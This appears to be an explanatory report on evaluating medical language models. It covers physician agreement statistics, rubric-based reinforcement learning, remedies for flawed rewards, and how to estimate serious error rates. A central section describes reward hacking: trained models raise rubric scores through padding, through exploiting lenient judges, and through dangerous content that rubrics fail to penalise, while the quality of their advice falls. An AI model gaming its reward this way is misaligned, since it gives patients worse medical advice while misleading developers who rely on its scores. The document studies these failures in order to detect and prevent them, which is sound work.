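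The conditions in *ClinAlign* favoured this kind of mistake. At least two physicians shared the 5.4 minutes per rubric, and that total probably includes the three votes on the better answer. Each physician therefore had less than three minutes to read a question, two answers and as many as 20 criteria. GPT-5.1 had also written the draft knowing which answer the majority preferred, so the draft probably read as a good justification for that choice. The 75.3% of rubrics that passed in the first round may have passed because the drafts were good or because the physicians deferred to them.

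Training on the physicians' edited rubrics instead of the drafts raised the small model's overall HealthBench score from 46.9% to 51.0%, and its score on a separate test of medical reasoning from 39.2% to 46.1%. Its score for safety and ethics fell from 85.3% to 81.7%. That may be chance, or the physicians may have removed some excessive caution that raises scores on the safety test.

Editing helped on most measures, but these results don't reveal what the drafts led physicians to overlook. Measuring that would have required a group of physicians who wrote rubrics without seeing a draft. An easier check would be to delete one essential criterion from each of 100 drafts and count how many physicians put it back. I expect missing criteria to be harder to spot than wrong ones, because physicians have to think of them without a prompt. Asking physicians to list their three most important points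 before they see the draft should help.

A shared omission in the edited rubrics can also spread to new ones. The team worked with physicians to condense the edited rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions. Adding them raised the small model's HealthBench score to 52.9%, but physicians did not edit the new rubrics individually.

### Percent agreement, kappa and the ICC

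Suppose two pharmacists judge the same ten replies to dosing questions:

| | Second accepts | Second rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 7 | 1 |
| First rejects | 1 | 1 |

They agree on eight of ten, so their percent agreement is 80%. But each of them accepts 80% of replies, and two people who accepted 80% at random would often agree by luck. Both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

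kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two clinicians both accept four replies, both reject four and split on two, each accepting one of those two, their percent agreement is 80%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.60. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

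In *ClinAlign*, the three physicians had a kappa of 0.47 when they chose between answers. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, which means two of them agreed 70% of the time on average. Their choices matched those of the ordinary users who had compared the same answers only 60% to 64% of the time, which is a good reason to ask physicians. Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, found a kappa of only 0.30 among eight specialists at a Swiss university hospital. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, Meditron-3, so they may often have been hard to tell apart. The specialists also disagreed more about answers that followed guidelines poorly.

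For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its common single-rater form, it is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(leftover))

Suppose the first pharmacist scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 for safety, and the second scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never give the same score, so percent agreement is zero, but they rank the replies in the same order. The replies' average scores are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, with a variance of 1.67. The pharmacists' averages are 3.5 and 2.5, with a variance of 0.5. There is no other variation in the scores, so the ICC is 1.67/(1.67 + 0.5), or 0.77.

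The ICC also depends on which replies the pharmacists score. If the replies were more alike, and one pharmacist scored them 4, 4, 5, 5 and the other 3, 3, 4, 4, the two would still be one point apart on every reply, but the ICC would fall to 0.40. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters disagree a lot, that the replies hardly differ, or both.

### What physicians disagree about

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of question, answer and criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so kappa is roughly 0.36 by the formula above.

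Differences between physicians and between criteria explain little of this disagreement. The physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, which means few physicians are consistently harsh or lenient. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance, mainly because some criteria are easier to meet than others, but it was much worse at predicting whether physicians would disagree.

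The other 81.8% of the variance was unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as noise in physicians' judgement, which overstates the problem. Their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so if one reply states the 24-hour limit and another doesn't, and both physicians mark this correctly, the difference still counts as unexplained variance. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a pair of graders is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 62% of the total, or 60% after subtracting the 2.4% attributed to the physicians. The remaining 22 points or so of the unexplained variance are real differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

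That is still a lot of disagreement, and some of it may arise because individual physicians judge inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show whether this is so. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) and repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

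The most useful result concerns uncertainty. In a subset of 8,526 cases, a separate group decision by physicians had already classified each question by the type of uncertainty in it:

| Uncertainty in the question | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| True medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

For questions with missing context, the odds ratio for disagreement, relative to questions without uncertainty, is (0.280/0.720) / (0.132/0.868), or about 2.55. Physicians can agree that a good answer should admit when the evidence is unclear, but each may fill in differently what a patient has left out. For example, one grader reads "earlier" in the Tylenol question as an hour ago, another reads it as this morning, and they reach opposite verdicts on the same reply.

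The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't seem to hold the criterion constant, so part of the effect may come from criteria about seeking context, which were the most disputed kind in the dataset, at 30.0%. Since 94.1% of cases had only two graders, a disagreement is nearly always one vote against one, with no majority to show which grader was unusual.

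### When experts apply different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked for broader judgements than whether a reply states the 24-hour limit. Three psychiatrists scored 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness, severity of potential harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the model explained its own limits. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and practising.

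Agreement was still poor. The pooled single-rater ICC was 0.269, and on the separate scales it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Values under 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The replies were fairly similar, with the psychiatrists' average scores all between 3.6 and 4.2, which may partly explain the low agreement.

Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm, although their table shows marginally more for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. On average, scores deviated by 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The differences between topics are small, but the disagreement on suicide and self-harm is worrying because a bad reply could kill someone.

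The standard remedy is to average over more raters. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the single-rater value R:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.269 and three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, which matches the value Jafari and colleagues report for the average of their three raters. Reaching 0.8 would take 11 raters, or 42 for boundaries.

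Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement isn't random error. If it were, using 11 psychiatrists would be expensive but would solve the problem, because their errors would largely cancel out. The most lenient psychiatrist, A, gave a higher score than the strictest, C, in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

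In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained their scores. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. B worried more about replies so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. All three positions are defensible. Averaging A's 4 with C's 2 gives a 3, which neither of them thinks is right, and adding more psychiatrists would only make that compromise more stable.

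The case is strong for boundaries but weaker for the other scales. There were only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, and they explained their reasoning after scoring. The evidence from the two harm scales is also confusing, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but treats C's high scores on these two as a sign that C saw more harm. If 5 meant best there too, C saw the least harm in the replies and was not consistently strict.

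### When physicians mostly agree

Two groups of physicians in *ClinConsensus* agreed much better with each other. One had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly more senior. Both groups judged the same answers by 11 models to 250 cases, using 30 criteria per case, for a total of 82,500 decisions per group. Zheng and colleagues treated one group's decisions as the reference and measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models, with a mean of 0.772.

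A macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to roughly 77% agreement and a kappa of about 0.54, because each group marked about half the criteria as met. Agreement on HealthBench was almost the same, at 77.5%, but kappa was only about 0.36 because physicians marked most criteria as met and would have agreed more often by chance.

Physicians can agree fairly well, at least on narrow questions. It is easier to judge whether a reply names the warning signs that call for an ambulance than whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 for safety. Agreement was lowest for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zheng and colleagues attribute low agreement to replies that sound plausible but leave emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans implicit, so one physician gives credit for what another finds missing.

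This doesn't refute Jafari and colleagues. The two groups agreed about whether replies met the criteria, and they could have agreed just as closely if the criteria had been wrong. If a rubric required every reply to state that it comes from an AI, psychiatrists A and C would grade that item almost identically but still disagree about whether it belongs in the rubric. Specific criteria move much of the disagreement from the graders to the rubric's writers.

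### What to do about disagreement

The easiest improvement is to give graders more context, since missing information is the one cause of disagreement on HealthBench that a developer can clearly fix. Adding "I took the last two an hour ago" to the Tylenol question would make graders agree, but in training it would also remove the model's reason to ask about the last dose, and the model is supposed to learn to ask. It is better to leave the patient's message unchanged and tell the graders what a good reply does when the patient hasn't said when they took the last dose.

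In adjudication, the graders discuss a disputed case or another expert decides it. This works when the dispute has a factual answer, such as a dose limit that one grader misremembered. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists. One of them would have had to give up a considered view, and a group can learn to conform through long discussion without its members becoming more correct. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Adjudicators should at least keep the original votes, so that others can see which labels were first disputed.

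Developers can also keep the disagreement in the training labels. *ClinAlign* used the majority vote, so the 44.8% of pairs on which its physicians split two to one got the same kind of label as the unanimous pairs. It could have recorded a two-to-one vote as a 67% preference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 points between the two answers' scores, whereas a label of 100% pushes the scores as far apart as training allows. But three votes are a crude measure of disagreement, because even if 90% of all physicians preferred answer A, three chosen at random would split 27% of the time. It makes sense to collect extra votes on the pairs that split, and to count only those that stay divided as controversial.

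Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and storing it with their scores. They would also respond to wide disagreement on a topic by making the model more cautious there or bringing in a person. Both suggestions are sensible, but the model must still reply when a user writes to it at night about wanting to die.

Where experts disagree about values, I think the developer or hospital should choose a policy, publish it and say who chose it. One such question is whether every reply about mental health must state that it comes from an AI. A strict rule might put off people who have no other support, while a loose one might leave some of them believing that they are talking to a professional. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores also settles the question, but in a way that nobody chose or has to defend. With a written rule, clinicians can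 grade replies consistently, and people who disagree with the rule know what to argue against. Patients and carers should also have a chance to object, but none of these projects asked them.

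## Testing whether the model learned good medicine or only the scoring rules

A rubric that clinicians agree on can still train a model badly, because the model learns whatever raises its score. Raising the score without getting better at what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A medical model that does this can keep scoring higher while its advice gets worse.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

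Most developers who train on rubrics use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each training question, it works like this:

1. The model writes several answers, usually 8 or 16.
2. A judge model marks the criteria, and each answer's points divided by the maximum give its reward.
3. Software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

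A clinician who writes a rubric sees none of the answers the model generates in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers per question in each of five passes, or about a million answers in total.

Suppose a rubric for the Tylenol question gives 5 points for asking when the last dose was, 4 for stating the 24-hour limit and 3 for listing the signs of an overdose. A sound reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 9/12. Another reply meets all three but adds that taking four caplets at once is fine for bad pain. That is 2,000 mg, twice the label's maximum single dose. No criterion covers single doses, so this reply scores 12/12.

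Suppose the model writes one dangerous reply that scores 12/12, two sound replies that score 9/12 each and a weaker reply that scores 7/12. The average reward is about 0.77 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.17. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the dangerous reply gets +1.33, the sound replies get −0.12 each and the weakest gets −1.09. Training therefore makes the dangerous reply more likely and the sound ones slightly less likely.

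Real rubrics have the same weakness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, then graded the original and altered versions with the same rubric. The score often did not change. In one example, a hundredfold dose error made no discernible difference. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics detected errors best when a criterion named the specific fact to check. Adding criteria for known types of error also helped, but someone had to think of the error beforehand, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers.

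### When the judge gives undeserved credit

A model can gain points because the judge misapplies a good rubric. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They had three leading models from different companies grade the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

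This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the three models on 82.9% of medical criteria. But a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers it grades later, because training rewards answers that exploit its mistakes.

The mistakes fell into three types of similar size. In the Tylenol case they might look like this:

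- The criterion requires both the 24-hour limit and the six-hour interval, and the judge gives credit for the limit alone.
- The reply says "follow the label", and the judge treats this as stating the limit.
- The reply mentions the liver, and the judge counts this as listing the signs of an overdose.

Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many, so a better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The evidence also comes from models grading models, but Mahmoud and colleagues compared the three models' unanimous rejections with medical experts' labels on other answers and found a macro-F1 of 80.5%, about as good as agreement between physicians.

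### When the rubric rewards the wrong answer

A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still give the dangerous Tylenol reply 12/12. When the three leading models graded with the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

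Mahmoud and colleagues blame omissions in the rubrics. About 90% of the points depended on an answer including specified content, and less than 9% on it avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list what a good reply should mention, but listing everything it should not say is nearly impossible.

The 78.4% figure depends heavily on the graders' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual correctness and mark down padding. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions, then different ones. One of their trained models beat the original model in 20.7% of comparisons under the first instructions and 88.6% under the new ones. They did not report how a model trained on the standard reward fared under the new instructions. The decline in factual correctness is more worrying than the overall preference, since a clinician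 might reasonably prefer a longer answer but not a less accurate one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline with a different test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a standard rubric reward and graded it on HealthBench. Coverage, the score on the criteria written for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on criteria that a group of physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek emergency care should not be buried in a long text.

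A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. On a separate set of answers, it agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65), and it did worst on complex responses. Appropriateness also fell when two other models did the judging, but by very different amounts. The evidence that appropriateness fell is therefore fairly convincing, but the estimates of how much it fell are not.

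*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency with easy points elsewhere. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming one more checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, while a harmless paraphrase raised it by 1.1. Developers can run this test cheaply, and a clinician can choose which recommendation to delete.

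The results suggest that summing points across criteria and omissions from the criteria both contributed to the decline. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer had to meet them together, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Keeping the sum but adding a criterion that the answer should address the question and suit the person asking recovered 8.2. This second gain is probably overstated, because the added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Shortening answers by 42% recovered only about one point, so length alone does not explain the decline.

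### What the remedies change

Researchers have proposed several changes to the reward, and the two Tylenol replies show how these changes differ. Suppose the sound reply has eight sentences, all correct and necessary, and the dangerous reply has twelve, and only the one about four caplets is bad.

| Reward | Sound reply | Dangerous reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sum | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Precision and coverage combined | 0.86 | 0.96 |
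| Protocol-level groups, with a clause against excessive doses | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correct, missing or wrong, with a general accuracy check | 0.80 | 0.60 |

**Precision objectives.** Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and calculate precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. They combine it with coverage, the usual rubric score:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

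The dangerous reply has a precision of 11/12 and a coverage of 1, so it still scores higher. It would score lower only if more than a quarter of its sentences were bad. A precision objective therefore discourages padding and frequent errors much more than it discourages a single lethal sentence.

The precision objective discourages padding well. Under the standard reward, answers grew from about 2,400 characters to 9,200, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. With the precision objective, answers averaged about 3,500 characters and won 68.0%, while coverage fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. Adding general criteria for necessity and correctness to the standard sum raised the win rate only to 4.3%. These win rates come from the grading instructions that stress correctness and conciseness, which are almost exactly the qualities the precision objective rewards.

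*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes protocol-level rubrics, which sort the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the steps of clinical care, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria and does not trigger its failure clause, a sentence describing what would make that step unacceptable. In the Tylenol example, the questions about timing and limits form a group worth 9 points, and a failure clause against exceeding the dose on the label removes all 9. Without that clause, the dangerous reply would still score 1.00. Someone still has to anticipate the danger, although "any dose above the label" is easier to think of than "four caplets at once".

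Training on these groups raised coverage from 32.1 to 35.0 and appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the original model's 54.1. Appropriateness was about the same, at 36.7, when the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, which needs no regrouping. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers that had scored best out of six on a rubric gave the highest appropriateness, 66.3. Its overall HealthBench score was about the same as the protocol-level method's, though it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam. These results make it worth trying before reinforcement learning. Selecting good answers once also gives a model less opportunity to exploit the rubric than rewarding it over hundreds of training steps.

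*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds consensus rubrics by having three language models write criteria independently and keeping only those that all three propose. The judge marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and every rubric includes general checks of factual accuracy and appropriateness. The dangerous reply loses marks if the judge recognises the error about four caplets, but otherwise gets full marks.

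The trained model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset, rose from 6.30 to 38.98. Training on a single model's criteria reached at most 26.02. Using consensus criteria raised the score to 32.71, marking wrong content raised it to 36.40, and comparing answers directly when their rewards tied added the rest. But HealthBench-Hard is also scored by rubric, and reward hacking raises rubric scores too. Requiring agreement can also remove the most valuable criterion if only one of the three models generates it.

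*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed thousands of physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones and used a language model to select those relevant to each question. Models trained on them beat models trained on criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and came close to those trained on physicians' own criteria. On one set of tasks, using all 29 criteria at once instead of only the relevant ones reduced a small model's score from 0.345 to 0.051. The method saves physicians a lot of time, but general criteria probably can't check the particular facts that Farrow and colleagues found most useful. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model could learn stock phrases and excessive disclaimers, and that stable answer length does not rule this out.

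Clinicians contributed to some of these projects, but in none of them did clinicians grade the trained model's answers:

| Remedy | Who graded the trained model's answers | What human experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Precision objective | GPT-5.4 | Nothing |
| Protocol-level rubrics | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with checks by other models | Physicians had written the test criteria |
| Consensus rubrics | GPT-4.1 on HealthBench-Hard, answer keys on the medical exams | Two medical experts rated the criteria for 17 questions |
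| Reusable criteria | GPT-4.1 | Physicians had written the test criteria, and two experts checked how 500 of the source criteria were grouped |

The two medical experts rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. These ratings are good evidence that the consensus criteria were better, but they do not show that the model trained on them gives better advice.

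### Comparing the reward curve with clinicians' judgements

The most direct test is to ask clinicians whether the answers improved as the reward rose. A developer can save copies of the model at intervals during training and give each copy the same questions, none of which were used in training or in writing the rubric. Clinicians then compare each copy's answer with the original model's, in random order, without seeing the rubric, the reward or the stage of training. They should say which answer is better for the patient and, separately, whether either contains an error that could change the diagnosis or treatment. The separate check for errors is needed because clinicians could prefer a dangerous answer that is well written.

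Blinding will be imperfect if later answers are four times as long. The developer can repeat some comparisons under a common length limit to see whether clinicians object to the content or only to the length.

The first copies of the model should come from early in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeat run and ended at 23.8 after 300, so more than 60% of the drop came in the first sixth of training. Other failures start much later. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praising answers, and recorded the reward with and without the bonus. On health questions, the model began to exploit the bias between step 68 and step 460, depending on the bias.

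When the reward and the clinicians' ratings diverge, both rise at first, then the reward keeps rising while the ratings level off or fall. With the weak judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward rose almost to the end, but the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so someone watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

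To find the cause, some clinicians can also apply the rubric to a sample of the answers, after they have given their overall verdict. While the reward is rising, the results point to different problems:

| Clinicians' overall verdict | Clinicians' own rubric scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | Improving | No sign of reward hacking |
| Flat or falling | Flat or falling | The judge gives undeserved credit |
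| Flat or falling | Improving | The rubric omits something important or weights it badly |

About 100 decided comparisons per copy give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so six copies would need 600 comparisons. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every comparison, the work takes 200 hours and costs $4,800 at the rate *ClinAlign* paid its physicians. Most developers can afford this, though specialists will usually cost more.

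Automated signals can help decide which copies to send to clinicians. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no judge and measures how close the model's ordinary answers have come to those it writes when it can see the rubric. In their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the score from the three leading models. But because it measures progress towards the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end of the run, even though the same three models, grading without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers.

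If the curves separate, the developer should go back to a copy from before the split, fix the judge or the rubric, and train again. The next check needs new questions, because the old ones gradually become another target if the developer keeps using them to choose copies. A hundred comparisons can show that a model's answers have become worse overall, but they would probably miss a dangerous dose that appears in one reply per 1,000.

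## Estimating the error rate before release

Before release, a developer or hospital needs to know how often the finished model makes a serious mistake. Estimating this rate requires reviewing far more answers than checking for a decline during training does, and the estimate must account for mistakes that reviewers miss.

### Designing the review

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a small review that others could copy. They put 150 patient questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, asking each model every question twice, and respiratory physicians graded the 900 answers.

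Reviewers should define a serious error before they see any answers, because the rate depends heavily on the definition and a developer who chose it afterwards could report the most favourable figure. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labelled each wrong option by the harm it could do. On average, the models chose a wrong option for 26.5% of the questions. For 12.0%, the choice could plausibly have led to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and for 1.8% it directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

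The model should also have the same instructions and reference material in the test as in use. When the models in this study received passages from an online radiology reference, the rate fell from 12.0% to 9.6%. It fell to 2.6% when they received short notes by clinicians who knew the right answer, but no real product will have such notes.

Test questions should resemble those that people will ask. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used GPT-5.2 to sort 18,707 consumer questions from six public test sets. Only 6.4% concerned children and 4.6% people over 65. Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5%, although it is the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the US. These gaps may be smaller than they look, because many people don't mention their age and may ask a chatbot different things than they ask a doctor. A developer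 with logs of real questions should sample from those instead of using public test sets.

Xiao and colleagues chose 50 low-risk, 50 moderate-risk and 50 high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency for four of the high-risk questions and three of the other 100, or 4.7% overall. If only 5% of real questions were high-risk, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 3%, or about 3.3%. Equal groups are good for studying emergencies but make the estimate of the overall rate less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of 200 answers to general exam questions, grouped by how confident the model was. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each group and 2.5 when the numbers were proportional to the groups' sizes.

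For each question about breathing, a panel of five clinicians wrote down the essential points, the warning signs, the acceptable levels of urgency and the mistakes that could cause harm. They did this before any model had answered, so a fluent answer could not influence the standard. An investigator who did no grading removed the models' names and formatting and shuffled the answers. Two physicians then graded every answer independently. They resolved some disagreements by discussion, and a third, more senior physician decided the rest under rules fixed in advance.

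The team left out questions that were too incomplete for a clinical judgement or on which the panel could not agree. This makes grading easier, but it removes cases in which a model may be especially likely to go wrong, possibly including the Tylenol question.

A report should give an interval with every rate. In the first round, ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in 5 of its 150 answers, Gemini in 9 and Grok in 15:

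| Model | Major safety errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 3.3% | 1.4% to 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.0% | 3.2% to 11.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.0% | 6.2% to 15.8% |

These numbers are good evidence that ChatGPT-5.5 made fewer major errors than Grok on such questions, but they are too small to show that it is safer than Gemini.

### How many answers a claim needs

By the 3/p rule, a developer who wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 random answers in which reviewers find no serious error. If the reviewers catch only a third of serious errors, it needs about 9,000. It can still make the claim after finding an error, but the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74 with one error, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three:

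| Serious errors found | Reviewers catch all | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 7,900 | 14,200 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 10,500 | 18,900 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 12,900 | 23,300 |

At five minutes per answer, reviewing 9,000 answers takes 750 hours, or 1,500 if two clinicians grade each one. A large developer can supply those hours, but a small hospital probably can't.

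Published reviews are often much smaller. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* reports only minor safety problems in groups of 36 answers, one group for each model and language. Even if a group of 36 contains no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 8%. Drug researchers have the same problem. The protocol *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* calculates that about 3,800 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing one case of a reaction that affects 0.079% of them. The researchers plan to enrol 20,000, partly because one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

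Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test with no failures provides. Suppose a model fails either once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000. A run of 520 answers with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it hardly helps to decide between them. For 3,000 answers with no failures, the ratio is about 4.5. Tests that unsafe models often fail and safe models rarely fail can distinguish the two with far fewer trials. For example, pharmacists could write questions designed to trick the model into approving a double dose. Such questions are a good way to find dangerous behaviour, but they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

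The sample-size figures also assume that the answers are independent. If a developer asks 300 questions ten times each, it gets 3,000 answers, but a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. When repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, m repeats are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate questions. With ρ = 0.5, ten repeats are worth about 1.8 questions, so the 3,000 answers count as only 545. Serious errors do seem to cluster. On each of the 15 worst questions in the study by Wind and colleagues, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error.

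### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

Suppose clinicians review 10,000 replies and flag 400 as seriously wrong, a flag rate f of 4%. They have a sensitivity s of 60% and a specificity c of 99%. If a fraction p of the replies is really wrong, the clinicians correctly flag a share s of that fraction. They also mistakenly flag a share 1 − c of the good replies:

f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives f = (s + c − 1) × p + (1 − c), and therefore

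p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.04 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 5.1%

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for models that grade other models. In the example, about 508 replies are wrong. The clinicians catch 305 of them, miss 203 and wrongly flag 95 good replies. The raw flag rate is only about one point too low because the false alarms offset nearly half of the missed errors.

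When errors are rare, a small mistake about specificity can greatly change the estimated error rate. If specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the same flag rate would imply a true rate of 3.4%. At 96%, false alarms would account for all the flags, and the estimate would be zero. The best remedy is to have senior clinicians check each flagged reply, of which there are only 400 here. If they correctly discard the 95 false alarms, 305 confirmed errors remain, or 3.05% of all replies. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 60% again gives 5.1%, without relying on an estimate of specificity.

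The correction also makes the estimate less certain. Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance, which for an error rate becomes

Var(p) ≈ [f(1 − f)/N + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/n₀] / (s + c − 1)²

where N is the number of replies reviewed, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of known errors and known good replies used to measure the reviewers. Suppose clinicians flagged 80 of 2,000 replies, caught 30 of 50 known errors and passed 495 of 500 good replies. The corrected estimate is still 5.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 7.4%. The uncorrected interval, 3.1% to 4.9%, is narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Even if the clinicians reviewed an unlimited number of replies, the interval would still run from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the remaining uncertainty is about the clinicians themselves.

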